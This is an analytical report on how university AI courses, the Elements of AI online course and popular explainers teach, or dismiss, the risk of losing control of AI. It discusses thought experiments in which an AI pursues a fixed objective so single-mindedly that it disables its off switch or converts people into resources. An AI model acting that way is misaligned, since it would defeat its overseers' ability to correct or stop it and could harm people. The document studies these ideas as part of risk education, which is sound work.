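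Assigned reading can cover some of what the slides omit. UT Austin's *Assignments* lists "Introduction, AI Ethics and Society" as the topic for the first week of the fall 2024 course. Students had to read the textbook's first chapter only through Section 1.1, though the instructors recommended at least skimming the rest. In the fourth edition, Section 1.1 includes the four approaches and the objection to fixed objectives, so students who did the required reading in that edition would have seen Russell and Norvig's main warning. The later section on risks and benefits, which includes the gorilla and King Midas problems, was optional.

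### A course in Basel

The University of Basel's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly for third-year students, keeps more of the textbook than Berkeley's course does. Helmert's slides from February 2026 give each of the four approaches its own part of the lecture and its own quotation, although Russell and Norvig dropped the quotations from the fourth edition, which the course recommends. The quotation for acting rationally comes from a 1993 book by George Luger and William Stubblefield. Russell and Norvig included it in their 1995 table but had replaced it by the second edition. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, the first lecture of *CS486/686 Winter 2026* (Poupart, 2026) also lists definitions from the old table, including Haugeland's and Bellman's. Material from an old edition can evidently stay in lecture slides for decades, and when a lecturer wrote slides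 before 2020, the textbook had no opening argument against the standard model to copy.

The Basel slides describe acting rationally as the most common view among AI scientists and as "what we use in this course". Just before the quotations, a slide on "what pop culture tells us" links to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *WALL·E*, among others, and the next slide gives "what scientists tell us". All the murderous machines in the first week's slides are pop-culture examples, which could lead students to think that scientists do not worry about such things.

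The same slides come very close to Russell's argument in an example about a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot returns to base if its battery is low, leaves any room where the owner is present, cleans the room if it is dirty and otherwise moves on. If it gains 1 point for each dirty room it cleans, and nothing else in its world changes, this short program is perfectly rational. If it instead loses 1 point for each dirty room at every time step, the program is no longer perfectly rational, presumably because delay now lowers the score. According to the slides, the designer specifies the performance measure, which is "sometimes clear, sometimes not so clear". A link at this point leads to a video that may show what can go wrong. The slides list safety among the things the measure might include, along with dirt, noise and energy use.

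A student who followed this example would understand that a machine's behaviour can be right by one measure and wrong by another, and that choosing the measure is hard. The text does not discuss what happens when the machine is more powerful than a vacuum cleaner. Ethics and safety are not among the course's 16 topics, which run from rational agents through search, logic and planning to reinforcement learning. The exam covers the slides, lectures and exercises, and the textbook is optional, so a student could get full marks without reading Russell and Norvig on risk.

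### Courses that treat risk differently

A lecturer can teach AI risk without Russell and Norvig. Listenmaa's (2015) lecture at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Artificial intelligence and superintelligence*, leaves out the textbook's four approaches to AI and starts with I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. The first slide ends with Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make. The second adds Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

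Listenmaa distinguishes narrow from general intelligence and then discusses present-day problems, such as bank loan decisions and liability for accidents with self-driving cars. The lecture ends with superintelligence, which Listenmaa describes as "powerful optimisation". In the lecture's example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would turn everything, including people, into computing hardware. Listenmaa also contrasts AI with a toaster, which engineers can make safe by listing what might go wrong. Even a chess program makes moves that its creators did not foresee. Students at this lecture learned about the ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence and about loss-of-control risk within an hour or two of each other, and the lecture used a version of the rational agent to explain both.

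Other lecturers treat AI risk with scepticism or through stories. Texas A&M University has a course that uses the fourth edition and aims to teach students to "discern sensationalism from science" about AI's possible impact on society. Students must show this in exams and in a communication project worth 15% of the grade, so the topic is required, but the wording suggests that exaggeration is the main problem. At the University of Illinois, Hasegawa-Johnson's *CS440/ECE 448 Lecture 1* (2026) uses Poole and Mackworth's textbook and includes an item called "The Golem vs. Frankenstein's Monster". Neither story comes from an AI textbook, but both match common pictures of AI risk. In the best-known versions, the golem is a clay servant that follows orders too literally, like a machine given the wrong objective, and the monster has feelings and a grievance, like an angry machine.

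### Surveys of syllabuses

A few slide decks cannot show what is typical, but the larger surveys mostly cover ethics courses. In 2017, Burton and colleagues wrote that there had been "a small number" of courses on AI ethics and gave two examples, one at Stanford and one at the University of Kentucky that used science fiction. By 2020, Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard had analysed more than 100 syllabuses for courses on technology ethics in general. The most frequent topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social implications of AI and data science, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026).

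*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* also cites a review of 250 computing programmes in which 33% required a standalone ethics course. The reviewers did not count ethics teaching inside technical courses, so some of the other 67% may still teach the subject. Some universities, for example, follow the Embedded EthiCS model, in which lecturers add ethics modules to existing computer science courses.

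The recent surveys of AI courses are small. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 syllabuses, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 US institutions. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score each syllabus on 20 criteria while playing four roles, such as instructor and department chair. The criteria include the diversity of the assigned authors and whether students learn about historical inequities. Because the researchers found many of the syllabuses by searching for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", their sample shows what fairness courses contain but not how common they are.

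In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) identified 16 relevant courses and examined six in depth. All six dealt with harms such as bias, misinformation, surveillance and job losses, as expected, because the study included only courses that engaged with societal impacts. More usefully, the study found that the courses with more mathematics explained clearly how a system causes harm but gave less attention to governance, while the courses with more social criticism often left out that explanation.

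In these surveys, ethics mostly means discrimination, privacy, surveillance and accountability. Zare and colleagues do not include loss of control in their list of harms, so even a complete count of ethics courses would not show how many students learn about it. Some universities teach it in a separate course on AI safety. Barak (2025) teaches one at Harvard, *CS 2881R*, but it is a graduate course that requires knowledge of probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning.

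### Guidelines and degree programmes

Professional bodies give risk a more prominent place than the slide decks do. About every ten years, a task force publishes guidelines for computer science degrees. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) jointly produced the 2023 version (CS2023), which recommends giving AI 12 of 270 core hours, or 4.4%. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* that CS2023 divides AI into 12 units, only five of which are part of the core that every student should take. Those five include "Applications and societal impact" but not "Agents and cognitive systems".

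Under the CS2023 guidelines, every computer science student should learn about AI's effects on society, while a unit on agents is optional. Basel and Berkeley do almost the reverse. The guidelines are only recommendations, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of any university applying them in full. *Comparative Analysis Vision of Worldwide AI Courses* (2024), by Xia, Li and Cheng, compared courses at 29 institutions with CS2023 and found that they matched well. But as Muzny and colleagues point out, the comparison relied on the names of courses and units. A name like "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" doesn't show how much time, if any, a course spends on societal impact.

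Muzny and colleagues' own study gives the best figures for the United States. They searched the websites of 569 institutions, which together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and found that 249 had some kind of AI programme by April 2026. The number of AI majors had grown from 62 to 73 since the end of January. They could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors:

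| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| Responsible or ethical AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

A student can therefore complete most AI majors, and about three-quarters of AI minors, without taking a course on AI ethics. They may still hear about risk in a general computing ethics course or in the general AI course, whose contents Muzny and colleagues did not examine. The general AI course matters more in minors, because 59 of the 87 require only one specific course. Muzny and colleagues have no separate category for AI safety, so a course like Barak's would have to be classed as ethics or "miscellaneous".

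### What a topic's place in the course may tell students

Students may judge a topic's importance by where the lecturer puts it in the course. A lecturer may drop a topic planned for the last week if the class falls behind, and busy students will probably skip one that is not on the exam. Putting ethics in a separate course can give students the impression that the consequences of AI are somebody else's job. Students at Basel may infer that risk is unimportant from its absence from a list of 16 topics, even if no one says so.

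The argument is plausible, but most of these arrangements could also support the opposite conclusion. When Austin put ethics in the first week, some students may have concluded that it was fundamental and others that it was a preamble to the real course. A university that pays for a whole term of AI safety is not treating the subject as trivial.

Andrews and colleagues write that a syllabus is often the first, and sometimes the only, document that signals whether a course takes justice seriously. They cite earlier work on syllabuses in support, but their own study did not include students. Zare and colleagues cite research suggesting that students find it harder to connect design decisions with real-world outcomes when ethics is taught as a separate subject. That research concerns students' ability to make the connection, and they might still think ethics is important.

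No known study has tested whether a topic's position in a course affects how serious students think it is. Lecturers on a large course with parallel classes could test this by giving every class the same lecture on loss of control, but choosing at random for each class whether it came in the first week, in the last week or as an optional extra. They would wait some months before asking all the students to rank AI risks, because at the end of term those who had just heard the lecture would remember it best.

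### Limited time, and courses without agents

Lecturers can reasonably defend leaving risk out on the grounds that they do not have time for everything. The guidelines for the Basel course call for "fewer topics, more depth" and for avoiding overlap with other courses. Two hours on human extinction would take time from search, logic or probability, which students may not be able to learn anywhere else, and an AI lecturer may know no more about extinction than the students do. This defence is strongest when students have to take another course that covers risk. More than 60% of the AI majors that Muzny and colleagues analysed do not require an ethics course.

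The rational agent may also matter less than the slide decks suggest, because many future AI developers learn their trade in machine-learning courses. Dragan and Abbeel advise students who want to be more competitive for AI jobs to take two other Berkeley courses, on machine learning and on deep learning. A typical machine-learning course starts with prediction. The student trains a model on examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam, and adjusts it to reduce a fixed measure of its errors. Russell would recognise this fixed objective as part of the standard model, but the exercise gives students no reason to think about off switches. Agents come back in reinforcement learning, which some machine-learning courses leave out.

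About 8% of the majors in Muzny and colleagues' study, or roughly five programmes, require machine learning but no general AI course. Their students could be a rough comparison group to test whether being taught the rational agent model affects how people picture AI risk.

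## Free online courses for the general public

University courses mostly reach people who have already chosen to study computing, but free online courses have taken some of the same ideas to artists, project managers and primary-school teachers. The main example is Finland's Elements of AI, which had more than 2 million sign-ups by 2026. Its opening chapter relies on the distinction between narrow and general AI, though it defines AI without the four approaches or the rational agent. Learners read that all present AI is narrow. Since the frightening machines in films are general, a learner can conclude that they are a long way off. Many researchers also thought so when the course opened in 2018, but AI has since changed too much for the argument to work.

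### A course for one per cent of Europe

The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened Elements of AI, which requires no programming, on 14 May 2018. Aschemann estimates in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* (2026) that the course's six chapters take 30 to 60 hours. According to the course website, the founders wanted to help people "to be empowered, not threatened, by artificial intelligence".

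Elements of AI was first meant to teach 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. When Finland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in 2019, its government gave the course to the other member states instead of the usual gifts of pens and notebooks. The new aim was to train 1% of EU citizens. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment reports in *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* that the European Commission translated the course into the EU's official languages and that Finnish embassies helped launch it.

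In May 2021 the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) reported, in *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, that 244,902 people across the EU had enrolled in the course and 15.9% of them had completed it. That is about 39,000 people, or roughly 0.009% of the EU population. If the 2 million people who had signed up worldwide by 2026 finished at the same rate, about 320,000 of them did. According to Aschemann, learners must do at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right to earn a certificate. Some people may therefore have read every page without being counted as finishers.

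The figures for Finland are inconsistent. FCAI quotes the university's rector as saying that about 2% of Finns had completed the course, which would be some 110,000 people, nearly three times the number of completions in the whole EU. The Ministry says instead that more than 2% had "attended" it. Either the EU total leaves Finland out or the 2% counts enrolments. In any case, the course reached too few people to change Finnish opinion much by itself. If 2% of Finns took it and the share of them who worried about runaway machines fell by 20 percentage points, the national figure would fall by 0.4 points, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect.

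### What learners read

*Elements of AI*, a blog post by a developer who writes as 솔웅 (2018), reproduces the first section of the course with a Korean translation. The section notes that even AI researchers have no exact definition of AI, then gives two characteristic properties. Autonomy is the ability to perform tasks in complex environments "without constant guidance by a user", and adaptivity is the ability to improve by learning from experience. Neither definition mentions an objective, so a learner can describe a self-driving car as autonomous and adaptive without asking what objective people have given it. Russell's criticism of the standard model starts from that question.

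Much of this section of the course is about misleading words. If someone calls a program "intelligent" because it detects skin cancer in photographs, listeners may assume that it could also cook dinner and fold the laundry. The course advises learners not to say "an AI", because AI is a discipline like biology. It also objects to putting intelligence on a single scale like temperature, and considers it meaningless to ask whether a chess program is more intelligent than a spam filter. It attributes some of the confusion to science fiction, arguing that fictional robots are usually people in disguise, from helpful servants to creatures that turn on their masters like the Golem of Prague, and that most such stories are best read as metaphors for human life.

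The last section of the first chapter covers Turing's test, its critics, and Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 10 of 30 judges by joking and changing the subject. The section then defines the two lower levels of AI, narrow and general. The Greek version, *Η φιλοσοφία της ΤΝ* ("The philosophy of AI"), describes narrow AI as handling one task and general AI as able to handle any intellectual task. It says that all the methods in use are narrow, that general AI belongs to science fiction, and that researchers have almost abandoned the idea after more than 50 years without progress. That text was still online on 14 June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

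The chapter then separately distinguishes "strong" AI, a mind that is truly intelligent and self-aware, from "weak" AI, which only behaves intelligently. This distinction comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person locked in a room answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. By the end of the chapter, learners should be able to tell realistic AI from science fiction.

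The course discusses harms in its sixth and last chapter, *Implications*, which has a section about predicting the future and another called *The societal implications of AI*. The second section gives several examples. A program that filters job applications can learn from past decisions to discriminate, even without a field for ethnicity, because names and addresses reveal it. LinkedIn asked people who searched for "Andrea" whether they meant "Andrew". New tools can put one person's expressions on another's face in a video. Researchers in Texas identified supposedly anonymous Netflix users by matching their film ratings with public ones on another site.

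The fourth topic is work. The course teaches that some jobs, such as driving a taxi, might disappear within a few years, but it advises learners to distrust the famous estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk, because it rested on subjective judgements about job descriptions. It also teaches that nobody can predict the future of AI. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the first chapter's confident statement that general AI is science fiction.

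### Why the Terminator would not come

In 2017, Teemu Roos, the computer scientist who leads the teaching, headed a slide "Why the Terminator will not come". He made a fuller case when the course opened, in the University of Helsinki article *Artificial intelligence needs people*, which also advertised the course as "featuring the facts presented in this text and more".

Roos first argued that AI systems are narrow. A program that beats people at chess is good only at chess, and even IBM's heavily advertised Watson was a collection of separate methods. Roos then disputed the idea that a machine might make itself ever more intelligent. Computers were getting exponentially faster but not exponentially better at solving problems, and scientific problems get harder as knowledge grows. People cope with this because they share a culture and work together, so Roos thought a machine was unlikely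 to overtake humanity's collective intelligence.

This is a serious argument against a sudden explosion of intelligence, because a machine that got 10% better at research might face problems that were 20% harder. It is less reassuring about slower progress. AI systems can also work together and pass on what they find, and by late 2026 they were writing much of the code at the companies that develop them. The first section of the course cites a headline claiming that Google's AI had built an AI better than any made by people, and describes it as one of the most misleading ever. The headline was an exaggeration at the time, but software now routinely helps to build its successor.

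Roos also rejected the paperclip factory, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people to get more raw material. Roos replied that to escape human control, the machine would have to understand people well enough to realise that paperclips are not all they want.

The reply is mistaken because an agent can know what people want without wanting it too. In the earlier gamble example, the agent may fully foresee the damage to the neighbour and still accept. Roos's point has some force for language models, which people instruct in ordinary words. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing is unlikely to take a request for paperclips as literally as the factory does, but it still needs to act on what it has understood.

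### From "narrow" to "safe"

Classifying AI as narrow or general implies nothing about its danger. Teachers made the distinction reassuring by adding that present systems are narrow, that only a general system could escape human control, and that general AI is far away, if it is possible at all. Together, these premises imply that worrying about loss of control is premature.

The reasoning is easy to remember and has spread well beyond Finland. In *Superintelligence is coming soon*, the public-education website AI Myths applies it to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The site argues that a calculator is already superintelligent in a narrow sense, so Bostrom must mean general AI, which nobody has or is "currently close to developing". A January column in The Korea Times (2026) still described narrow AI as "everything we have now" and as capable of one task. The columnist had been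 reading introductory articles on AI.

By late 2026, the premise that present AI systems can each do only one task was false in any useful sense. The same model can write software, explain a contract and prove new theorems. Describing all of this as one task, predicting text, is too broad to identify anything the model cannot do, just as "answering letters" can describe a person's job whether the letters are about plumbing or quantum physics.

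The premise that only general systems are dangerous was doubtful even in 2018. A machine that can plan far enough ahead to disable its off switch doesn't need unrelated skills, such as writing poetry. Someone could also link many narrow systems, including some that design and train others, and the combination might do things that none of its parts could. The premise is more plausible for the most extreme scenarios, because a machine would need many skills to hold out against governments and armies, but smaller failures of control require far fewer.

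The course's view that general AI was far away had respectable support. In Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* (2018), published three weeks after the course opened, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking". But Moore was talking about imitating how people think, which Russell and Norvig call "thinking humanly". Researchers could give that up and still aim for a machine that does everything people can do. The month before the course opened, OpenAI had published a charter that made general AI the company's purpose, so it was already an exaggeration to say that researchers had almost abandoned general AI.

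The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, made the sceptical case more carefully. It pointed out that AI systems invented basic facts and handled unfamiliar events badly, and said it was "far from certain" that improving current methods would ever reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. AI systems are still unreliable in late 2026, but they can do a far wider range of things than this passage suggests, and AGI no longer belongs in the same category as time travel by any of the usual definitions.

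Even if general AI were 30 years away, the conclusion would also require that people could learn to control it before it arrived. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows whether any obstacles remain or how long they would last. It points out that machines once could not draw, talk or write code. Past success is a weak guide to which obstacles will be overcome next, but it is a reason not to treat 50 years of failure as proof that the next 50 will fail too.

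### An old page with new paragraphs

Reaktor's education business, now called MinnaLearn, also runs other courses. One of them has a page called *General and narrow AI*, which contains new material as well as all the old.

The page first places general AI in the entertainment industry, along with the Terminator and the android Data from *Star Trek*, and says this is "unlikely to change for a long time to come". The next paragraph presents that opinion as a past one, saying that recent advances in generative AI may turn fiction into reality much sooner and that OpenAI hopes to achieve general AI before the end of the decade. The reading list has changed in the same way. It still includes a 2020 article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought superintelligence was very distant, but it now also lists a December 2023 article about OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, with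 a note that it may cast doubt on Etzioni's conclusion.

The page also gives an example from April 2021, when a committee of the Finnish parliament consulted Project December, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, about education, poverty, unemployment and sustainable development. When Roos tested it too, the chatbot suggested a coup if the rich refused to share their wealth. The example is meant to show that narrow AI predicts a plausible answer without understanding the context. An added paragraph explains that later models take in more context and that companies have fitted them with guardrails. The page's conclusion, presumably unchanged, is that all current AI solutions are "therefore narrow AI".

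The "therefore" no longer follows from what comes before it. A system that can discuss four areas of policy is an odd example of software that solves "one task at a time". MinnaLearn's definition of general AI also makes the conclusion very hard to overturn, because it requires a system to understand what it is doing and to be self-aware. Elements of AI includes self-awareness in its definition of strong AI, not general AI. Under MinnaLearn's definition, a machine could outperform people at every job and still count as narrow if nobody could show that it was conscious. Russell's argument about fixed objectives does not depend on consciousness, so a learner who used this definition to judge the danger would be looking for the wrong thing.

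### Other courses, and schools

Andrew Ng launched AI for Everyone in 2019 on Coursera, the online education company he co-founded. The course is mainly for people in business, and most of it covers how to choose AI projects and organise a company to carry them out. Ng distinguishes narrow from general AI in the first week and draws the same lesson as Roos. He says rapid progress in narrow AI has misled people into expecting progress in general AI and fearing evil robots, although general AI might be decades or even centuries away. The last week covers bias, attacks that trick AI systems, harmful uses such as faked videos, and jobs. Ng describes the expectation of superintelligent killer robots as too *optimistic* a view of AI because it overrates the technology. His course therefore gave prospective managers much the same account of which risks were real as Elements of AI gave citizens.

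The Great Courses' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a paid video series made after chatbots became common, tells viewers to "look beyond the doomsday scenarios" and worry instead about AI-generated junk, privacy and digital security. Its outline still begins with the Terminator and other film robots. Delft University of Technology's open course on robots in society, by contrast, points learners to both worries and doubts about superintelligence. Its page *Super intelligence* links to a "Superintelligence FAQ", Tim Urban's long blog post on the road to superintelligence, and a talk by Adnan Darwiche on whether AI has human-level intelligence or only animal-like abilities.

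Schools have been slower to adopt AI as a subject. In the United States, AAAI and the Computer Science Teachers Association started the AI4K12 project in 2018 to work out what children should know about AI. The project chose five "big ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. The second uses the textbook's vocabulary, describing agents that keep a representation of the world and reason with it. The fifth is that AI can affect society for better or worse. None of the five headings concerns how capable AI might become, so a teacher could cover them all without mentioning the ladder or the reassurance that goes with it. The AI literacy framework that the European Commission and the OECD drafted in 2025 puts more weight on what pupils do. Its four areas are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it.

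### Attention to present harms, or a lesson in dismissal

Roos challenged the Terminator image of AI because, in Roos's view, it drew attention away from more important concerns. In the 2018 article, Roos called algorithmic bias the pressing issue and regretted that "the foolhardy optimists and the doomsday prophets" were the loudest voices. In FCAI's 2021 announcement, Roos described the course as "a kind of science-based vaccination" against hype and misleading headlines.

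This approach has much to recommend it. If a biased hiring program rejects a woman's application, she can complain and the law can help her, but only if someone notices the bias. A person who thinks that AI risk means a metal skeleton with red eyes will not look for it in hiring software. The course gave people specific things to look for, and its last section, which 솔웅 also copied, says that the most important decisions about AI are political. MinnaLearn's *AI ethical implications*, from another course, also concentrates on privacy, bias and accountability. On the Elements of AI website, one graduate lists AI's ethical risks and its effect on society among the biggest takeaways. The providers chose that testimonial, however. Another graduate reports having learned that AI's terminology is "scarier than the core concepts".

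Roos's case assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that those who fear robots less will worry more about discrimination. But people might instead conclude that those who warn about AI tend to exaggerate, and worry less about all of its risks. Or concern about one danger might make them take the others more seriously. No one can tell from the course's content which of these happened.

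Critics object that the reassurance taught people to dismiss a real danger along with a silly picture of it. Roos did discuss a machine with the wrong objective, the paperclip factory, but called it unrealistic. A learner who concluded that frightening AI is science fiction could dismiss that machine as readily as the Terminator, along with any later warning that sounded like a film. Critics can point out that the first chapter set out to teach this kind of sorting, among other skills. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was already worried about such confusion in 2018. Two of his articles from that year, reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, discuss misinformation about superintelligence and the use of scepticism about it as a political tool.

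Some writers still dismiss AI risk as science fiction even when they are no longer discussing narrow AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* discusses systems like ChatGPT and Claude, and explains the idea that they might escape control as "a persistent trope of science fiction". Films may well explain why the scenario is familiar, but they do not make it any less likely. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, replies that AIs with their own goals and the ability to improve themselves would be such a large change that anyone who expects a normal future needs to defend that expectation. This rightly shifts the dispute to whether AIs will develop such goals.

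The order of topics in Elements of AI somewhat strengthens the critics' complaint. The passage on general AI comes at the end of the first chapter. The opening section mentions fake news and faked videos, but the main discussion of bias, privacy and work comes in the sixth chapter. Most people who enrolled in the EU did not complete the course, and those who gave up halfway would have read the reassurance about general AI but not the discussion of harms that it was supposed to make room for. A provider with records of which pages people opened could count these readers. It could then ask those who stopped after the first chapter, and those who reached the sixth, which dangers of AI they took seriously, although people who finish a course probably differ from the others before they start.

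## Popular explainers and news coverage

The idea that AI advances in stages from narrow AI to superintelligence came mostly from outside the textbooks. A futurist, two editors looking for a book title and a philosopher gave the stages their popular names, and in 2015 a blogger presented them in sequence to a mass audience. Teachers then adopted that sequence. Journalists have written far more about jobs, deception and bias than about superintelligence, despite the impression given by headlines about the end of humanity.

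### How "strong AI" changed its meaning

John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the paper that contains the Chinese room argument. He used "weak AI" for the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers test hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". Neither view concerns how much a machine can do. A believer in strong AI could credit even a very limited program with understanding, such as Searle's main target, which answered questions about short stories. It was also possible to reject strong AI and still expect machines to outperform people at every job.

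In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) recalls that by the early 2000s the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel saw two problems with the term "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning.

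Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but found nothing better, and only later learned that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks. The term appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. That echo encourages people to think of intelligence as a single quantity, which Elements of AI warns against. Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

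Textbook authors adopted these changes after others had made them. Russell and Norvig cite Goertzel and Pennachin's book when they mention AGI in the third edition of their textbook, and in the fourth they note that "strong AI" has shifted from Searle's meaning towards human-level ability.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the name of the top rung. The idea had appeared in a respectable 1965 paper by I. J. Good, but for much of the time in between it circulated among enthusiasts. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), attributes his standing to "bringing order to ideas" that might not have survived outside the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem where they formed".

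*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why, sorts AI into three "calibers". It gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for general AI, leaving out Searle's question about minds. Its definition of superintelligence is Bostrom's, in a version from the late 1990s that mentions "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills".

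The change in meaning can mislead people who hear the phrase in both senses. Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, if correct, shows that strong AI in his sense is false, but not that strong AI in Urban's sense will never arrive. A reader who remembers only that a philosopher refuted "strong AI" may conclude that general AI is impossible and that nobody needs to worry about losing control of it.

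### One ladder, two lessons

Urban and the Finnish course Elements of AI both classed all the AI of their day as narrow. The course treated this as a reason not to worry about runaway machines. Urban thought AI might progress from narrow to superintelligent within decades, a road that people "may or may not survive".

They disagreed because Roos expected research to keep getting harder, while Urban expected technological change to keep accelerating. Urban thought a machine well above the human level might need only hours to become much more intelligent than it already was.

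The second part of the Wait But Why essay (2015) takes its dates from a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom questioned hundreds of AI experts at several conferences. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The median chance of then reaching superintelligence was 10% within two years and 75% within 30. Urban guessed that the chance would be about 50% within 20 years, added 20 years to 2040, and presented 2060 as the median expert's most realistic date. Medians can't be combined this way, so 2060 was Urban's estimate rather than the experts'. Urban also cites a poll in which only 2% of respondents thought that general AI would never arrive, but the respondents were attending a conference on general AI.

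Urban's essay describes the optimists' case at length before turning to the pessimists, and reports that the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a good outcome a 52% chance on average and a bad one 31%. Even so, readers took the essay as an introduction to danger. In *The AI Revolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan reported that the first part had 22,000 shares by the day the second came out, and predicted that the essay would be "the go-to popular introduction to AI risk" for several years. In *Wait But Why*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, Guan (2015) recommended it as "a perfect primer for the layperson".

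From there it moved into teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded Urban's essay for a series of audio versions of its course texts, and Delft's open course on robots links to the essay. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, took the three levels from Urban, along with the joke that a narrow AI will "look at you blankly" if you ask it about anything else. The joke reveals the source as clearly as the Bellman quotation does on the Basel slides. Most lecturers who teach the three levels give no such clue to their source, which could be Urban, Bostrom or a company's website.

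### Hintze's four types of AI

Another popular scheme, which divides AI into four types, began as a response to a White House report. In 2016 Arend Hintze, who studied the evolution of intelligence at Michigan State University, objected that the new report was almost entirely about "the boring kind of AI" and had dismissed Hintze's branch of research in half a sentence. The reply appeared in The Conversation and then on Robohub as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016).

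Hintze sorted machines by what they can represent. A reactive machine responds only to the present situation. Deep Blue, for example, chose each move from the current position and ignored earlier moves, except to apply one rule about repetition. A machine with limited memory also uses the recent past, as a self-driving car does when it tracks other cars' speed and direction, but it does not build up experience over the years as a human driver does. A machine with a theory of mind would represent other people's thoughts and feelings. A self-aware machine would represent itself, and Hintze thought such machines were probably far off.

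In Russell and Norvig's terms, this is a path towards thinking humanly. It suited Hintze's research, which used simulated evolution to let machines develop their own representations. Hintze did not intend it as a guide to danger, although he said that a reactive machine is easier to trust because it always does the same thing in the same situation.

A public radio station passed the list on to its listeners in Michigan Public's *MSU researcher looks to biological evolution for clues to improve artificial intelligence* (2017). Companies then merged it with the ladder. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* presents the ladder as a classification by "capabilities" and Hintze's types, without naming Hintze, as a classification by "functionalities". It combines them as follows:

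| Hintze's type | Hintze's example | IBM's place for it on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive machines | Deep Blue | Narrow AI |
| Limited memory | Self-driving cars | Narrow AI |
| Theory of mind | None yet | General AI |
| Self-awareness | None yet | Superintelligence |

The combination is unjustified, because a machine could be superhuman at every task without being self-aware, or self-aware without being very clever. IBM puts self-awareness at the top of the ladder, which teaches readers that the most capable machines would also have feelings and "beliefs and desires of their own". Readers who learn this version will probably picture a dangerous AI as one that has developed a will of its own, though Russell's coffee-fetching robot could disable its off switch without one.

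Other organisations have copied the merged version. *What is AI?*, a University of Nevada, Las Vegas page for the university's members, credits IBM for its tables. One table lists general AI and super AI as "Theoretical" in a column headed "Existence". The Indian School of Business's *AI at a Glance* also puts reactive machines under narrow AI, with Deep Blue as the example. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* adds the three levels to the four types. TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* attributes the four types to "experts", though they come from one researcher's article.

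Coursera does credit Hintze, citing the original article. But it shares with IBM an example that Hintze did not use, Netflix's recommendation engine, which both companies class as a reactive machine. Either one took the example from the other or both took it from the same source. The example is also strange, because a system without memory could not recommend films based on what a customer has watched. Coursera adds that reactive AI works well in self-driving cars, but a few paragraphs later gives them as a good example of limited memory.

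Errors like these help trace who copied from whom, and suggest that some writers repeated the categories without thinking much about them. IBM still classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat", and UNLV's table repeats the classification.

### What the news has covered

Reporters were writing about loss of control before ChatGPT. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed 30 years of The New York Times and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in the most recent years studied, as had hopes for healthcare and education. The timing roughly fits Bostrom's book and Urban's essay, but deep learning was also progressing rapidly then, and the archive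 cannot show which of these the reporters were responding to.

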